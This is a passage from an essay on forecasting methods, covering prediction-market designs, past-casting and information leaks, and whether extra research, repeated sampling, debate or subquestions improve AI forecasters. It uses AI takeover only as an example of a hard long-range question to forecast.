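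*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) suggests a market with play money in which a random draw decides who wins. If the final price of a hypothesis is 60%, the people who bet on it have a 60% chance of winning, whatever the truth. The paper argues that participants can be led to share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the market would resolve correctly. This could work well for a mathematical conjecture, where experts might combine their knowledge into a proof that anyone can check. Experts on AI takeover can also pool their evidence, but they won't be able to combine it into a proof.

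Such schemes still need participants to converge on answering honestly. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in peer prediction, the older family of methods that includes reciprocal scoring, truth-telling is one of many stable outcomes, and uninformative answers can earn rewards at least as high. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, would combine peer prediction with nearer-term indicators and regular scoring against the current forecast. It would keep these interim scores separate from verified facts so that people don't mistake a popular view for an established fact.

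Alexander's post also describes a chain of markets. Bettors in 2095 would bet on what happens by 2100, bettors in 2090 would bet on the 2095 price, and so on back to the present. Each market would pay out within five years. Unlike two teams predicting each other today, each later group would know about five more years of events, so bettors who shared a mistake could lose money as the evidence against it arrived.

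This might work for Alexander's question of whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. It would work badly for AI takeover, because people who bet on a takeover probably couldn't collect their winnings if it happened. They would have little reason to bet on it in 2095, so the price would be close to zero even if the risk were high. Bettors in 2090 would expect that low price and bet accordingly, as would everyone before them. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying people for their predictions of each other while they can still spend the money.

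## AI forecasters given more research and reasoning

Someone who has studied a question for ten hours can't go back and answer it as if they had studied it for one. Researchers can avoid this problem with AI systems by letting a system make a single web search before it forecasts, then giving the same question to a fresh copy that has no memory of the first attempt and can make a hundred searches. Both forecasts come from the same system, so differences in ability or motivation can't explain why one is better. The human tournaments lacked this comparison, and with AI it is practical to repeat it on a thousand questions.

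### Past-casting and leaks

Researchers often use past-casting to avoid waiting for outcomes. They ask an AI system to forecast something that has already happened, using only information from before a chosen date, so they can score the answer immediately.

The main risk is that the model has access to information from after the forecast date. It may have learned the outcome during training, so the event has to come after its training data ends. Search engines can also return pages updated after the forecast date. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had trouble with the date filters of commercial search tools, so they gave AI agents a fixed archive of news articles instead.

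Leaks are a particular problem for measuring the value of extra research, because a forecaster who searches more is more likely to find one. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a past-casting test in which leaks affected 1.65% of search results. If each result has that chance of a leak, someone who reads 50 results has a 56% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9835⁵⁰). Many leaks won't reveal the answer, but those that do will make extra research look more useful than it is.

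### A library of 52,000 findings

FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research* describes a past-casting experiment from 2026. The company sells AI forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in showing that research improves forecasts. Its staff extracted about 52,000 findings from 4,517 explanations that AI agents had written for their forecasts on 1,515 questions, and discarded the agents' reasoning and probabilities. Each finding is a checkable fact, such as that the International Monetary Fund's calendar listed no meeting on Lebanon before July.

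They then showed an agent the findings that seemed relevant to a question and asked it to update its forecast. They excluded findings dated after the question's cutoff and tested only agents that had contributed nothing to the library. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which AI researchers usually put on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. With all 52,000 findings available, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved its score by 0.0022 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 0.0166. As the library grew, GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement rose from 0.0004 to 0.0019, 0.0098 and then 0.0166. Neither agent's gains had levelled off at the largest library size.

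For an event that happens, an improvement of 0.0022 is like raising a forecast from 70% to 70.4%, and an improvement of 0.0166 is like raising it from 70% to 72.9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that AI models were improving by about 0.016 a year on a different set of questions. By that rough comparison, the library improved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts by about as much as a year of progress would, and Opus 5's by as much as less than two months would.

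Opus 5 probably gained less because it had already found more information on its own. On 32 questions, a judge compared the two agents' explanations and marked the decisive facts, those that would get a forecaster most of the way to the answer. Opus 5 alone found 23.7% of these facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 7.5%. The comparison couldn't include decisive facts that both agents missed.

FutureSearch also measured how much an agent's forecasts vary when it answers the same question more than once. When the agent repeated only the final judgement, using the same findings, its forecasts had 22% to 29% of the variance they had when it repeated the whole process. Most of the variation therefore came from differences in what the agent found. The company concludes that search limits accuracy more than reasoning does.

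The variance does not fully support that conclusion, because repeating a forecast reveals only noise. A model that consistently overestimates the chance of dramatic change can produce forecasts that agree closely and are all wrong. An earlier experiment by the company's own staff also found that judgement mattered. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave three models the same research on about 1,500 questions. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.155, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. The gap may be smaller for newer models, which FutureSearch reports are similarly well calibrated when given the same findings.

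The library also doesn't show what happens when one forecaster does more thorough research, because its contents came from thousands of separate attempts. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of finding a particular fact, 14 attempts have about a 51% chance of finding it at least once. Repeated attempts work well for finding a court order or a committee's calendar, which can help with many questions, but no number of attempts can find a fact that doesn't exist yet.

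### Longer reasoning and fresh starts

Goel and colleagues, who don't work for a forecasting company, tested AI agents on 330 questions about the news from January to March 2026. The agents moved through the period one simulated day at a time, reading new articles and revising their forecasts. The agents had to name the answer themselves, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal, so even the best one was right only about 25% of the time.

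The researchers ran that agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at five levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose up to the second-highest level but didn't improve further at the highest. The agent also searched much more at the higher levels, so longer reasoning doesn't account for all of the gain. In a separate test, the agent forecast each question one day before it resolved. Its accuracy was 31.2% when it searched freely, about twice its accuracy when given the results of a single search.

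That 31.2% was also better than the 24.8% the same agent achieved by updating its forecasts day by day with access to the same news. It may have done better on separate questions because it gave each one its full attention. It may also have stayed too close to its earlier forecasts when updating them. To test the second explanation, the researchers started several agents from a weaker model's forecasts. After three months of news, and feedback showing that the forecasts were poor, all of them still scored worse than if they had made no forecasts.

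People may not behave the same way, but someone who has revised an 8% forecast of AI takeover for years could try the same check by asking a colleague who has never seen the number to review the evidence and make a new forecast.

### More samples, debate and smaller questions

Researchers can also use extra computing power to ask a model the same question repeatedly and average the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system tested on 1,610 questions, found that averaging was critical to accuracy but that minor variations on it brought no meaningful improvement. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of a system based on GPT-5.1 improved its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

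These two scores are enough to estimate what further runs would add. As with people's forecasts, averaging n independent answers divides their variance, V, by n. The expected Brier score is therefore:

Expected score = (error of the long-run average)² + V/n

Averaging ten runs instead of using one removes 0.9V from the score, where V is the variance of single answers around the model's long-run average. The observed improvement was 0.0100, so V is about 0.011, and single answers typically differed from that average by about 10.5 percentage points. Averaging a million runs would improve the score by only another 0.0011. The remaining 0.1406 comes from errors that every run shares and from chance.

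The paper's own method did better than ten runs. It revises each forecast using the system's answers to logically related questions. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Forecasters can use such checks on questions about 2100, although consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

Debate has produced weaker results. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three AI models forecast 202 questions that had already resolved. The models then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and answered again. The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

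| Group | Background information | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017). It is comparable to raising the probability assigned to the true answer from 60.6% to 61.8%. Since the researchers ran four such tests, a stricter threshold of 0.0125 would be reasonable, and the result would narrowly miss it. Giving models more background information before the debate didn't significantly improve their forecasts, but this information came from short summaries of Metaculus comments, which may have left out whatever was useful.

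There is a theoretical reason to expect little improvement from using several copies of one model. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof that, in a simplified model of debate, agents who start with identical information don't become more accurate on average over successive rounds. It also cites a finding that language models' errors are over 60% correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging the forecasts of any number of equally good models would reduce the typical error by at most 23%.

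Breaking a question into smaller ones looks more promising. Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, then research and forecast them before forecasting the original. The Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The questions were about events that hadn't happened when the agents did the research, which greatly reduces the risk of leaked answers. But the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.122 to 0.161 without subquestions, and 0.115 to 0.149 with them), and the subquestion research was done two days later, so it could include newer facts.

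The improvement came from better calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while discrimination, the ability to tell which events would happen, got slightly worse. If the extra research had uncovered many decisive facts, we would expect discrimination to improve. The models in the study tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", and thinking through the steps needed for a "yes" may have corrected some of this. If so, part of the benefit might carry over to questions with no decisive facts to find. But Carlsmith's reviewers worried that dividing a question into steps can make a forecast too low, and we can't tell from these short-range questions whether that happens with AI takeover.

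### AI forecasters and the best humans

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-range questions, so these experiments matter more than they would if AI systems forecast poorly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The humans had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still did better than every AI system.

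ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed 2024 baseline, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison.

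For some questions, ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had reliably beaten that price. Some of the systems' accuracy on these questions may therefore come from the work of the market's traders. No market price for AI takeover by 2100 has a comparable record of accuracy.

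AI systems also seem to be worse at conditional questions, and many forecasts about AI are conditional. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless started using AI models to forecast catastrophic risks. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard that combines forecasts from several leading models and tracks how they change. Frequent updates cost almost nothing with AI models, but nobody knows whether the models' short-range accuracy extends to forecasts of catastrophic risks.

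### How much room is left?

Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) argues that AI systems probably haven't reached the limit of what anyone can predict. If they had, more research and reasoning wouldn't help much. Alexander was responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film revenues. Reeves suspected that most of the remaining error was due to chance.

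Alexander replies that sports are a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. He makes rough guesses about the limit, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI improves on humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. If its lead is like that of chess programs over human players, it will reach 85. He calculates that if a prediction market gives 50% to something that will happen, forecasters at these three levels would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

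He makes clear that these guesses are analogies, and progress in forecasting may not resemble progress in chess. He also suggests that some long-range questions about AI, such as whether it will take most human jobs by 2050, could be unusually predictable. Someone who fully understood AI could foresee whether current methods will keep improving, and someone who fully understood economics could work out whether cheap AI labour will replace people. If both answers already follow from facts about the world, the outcome depends very little on chance.

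Some evidence supports this for technical predictions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions held up, including one about the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. One successful scenario is weak evidence, since people remember it partly because it succeeded.

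Most forecasters have done worse even on technical questions. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Repeated errors in the same direction look more like bias than chance, which fits the idea that better forecasts were possible. But forecasters already knew their earlier forecasts had been too low, and knowing this didn't correct the error.

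Even a little political uncertainty would also make the outcome much harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2050, but there is a 30% chance that governments will prevent it for reasons nobody can foresee. The best possible forecast is then 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

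Some questions can be easier to forecast with a distant deadline. If the technology would be ready by 2032 and wars or regulation could delay it by at most ten years, it is hard to predict whether it will be ready by 2035 but easy to predict that it will be by 2050. AI takeover, however, may depend on what a few companies and governments do at a critical time, and extra years won't make those decisions more predictable. Alexander's suggestion is therefore more plausible for AI's capabilities than for whether humans will keep control of it.

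Even if a question is predictable in principle, research may not be able to answer it now. For example, it may already be settled whether current training methods can make a much more capable AI system reliably safe, but nobody has written the answer down. A forecaster can't find it by searching 52,000 documents and may have to wait for someone to run the experiments.

### Models trained on old text

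Researchers could in principle test an AI model's forecasts over decades without waiting for the outcomes. They can train a model only on old text, ask it about the following decades and score its answers against what happened. Nobody appears to have published such a test with scored probability forecasts, let alone one that varies how much research or reasoning the model does.

In the nearest attempt, *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model on text from before 1931 and measured how poorly it predicted the words of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

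This levelling-off doesn't mean that the 1990s were as predictable as the 1960s. A description of a moon landing may score as surprising because its words are unfamiliar to the model, even if a person in 1930 could have given a sensible probability of reaching the moon. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers to direct questions about the future expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

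Leaks of later information are a problem here too. The model had learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and some facts about the United Nations, probably because modern introductions or misdated documents had slipped into its training text. Levine and colleagues also used modern AI models to train it to hold conversations, which could pass on modern ideas. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 2,344 historical events, built partly to check whether their own model contains information from after 1913.

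With a more capable model and cleaner text, researchers could ask for the probabilities of thousands of events between 1931 and 1960, giving some copies of the model far more time and documents than others. Nobody has been able to run such an experiment on long-range deliberation with people. But the forecasts could be scored against only one history. A model that failed to foresee the Second World War would also get hundreds of related questions wrong, so thousands of questions might amount to only a few independent tests.
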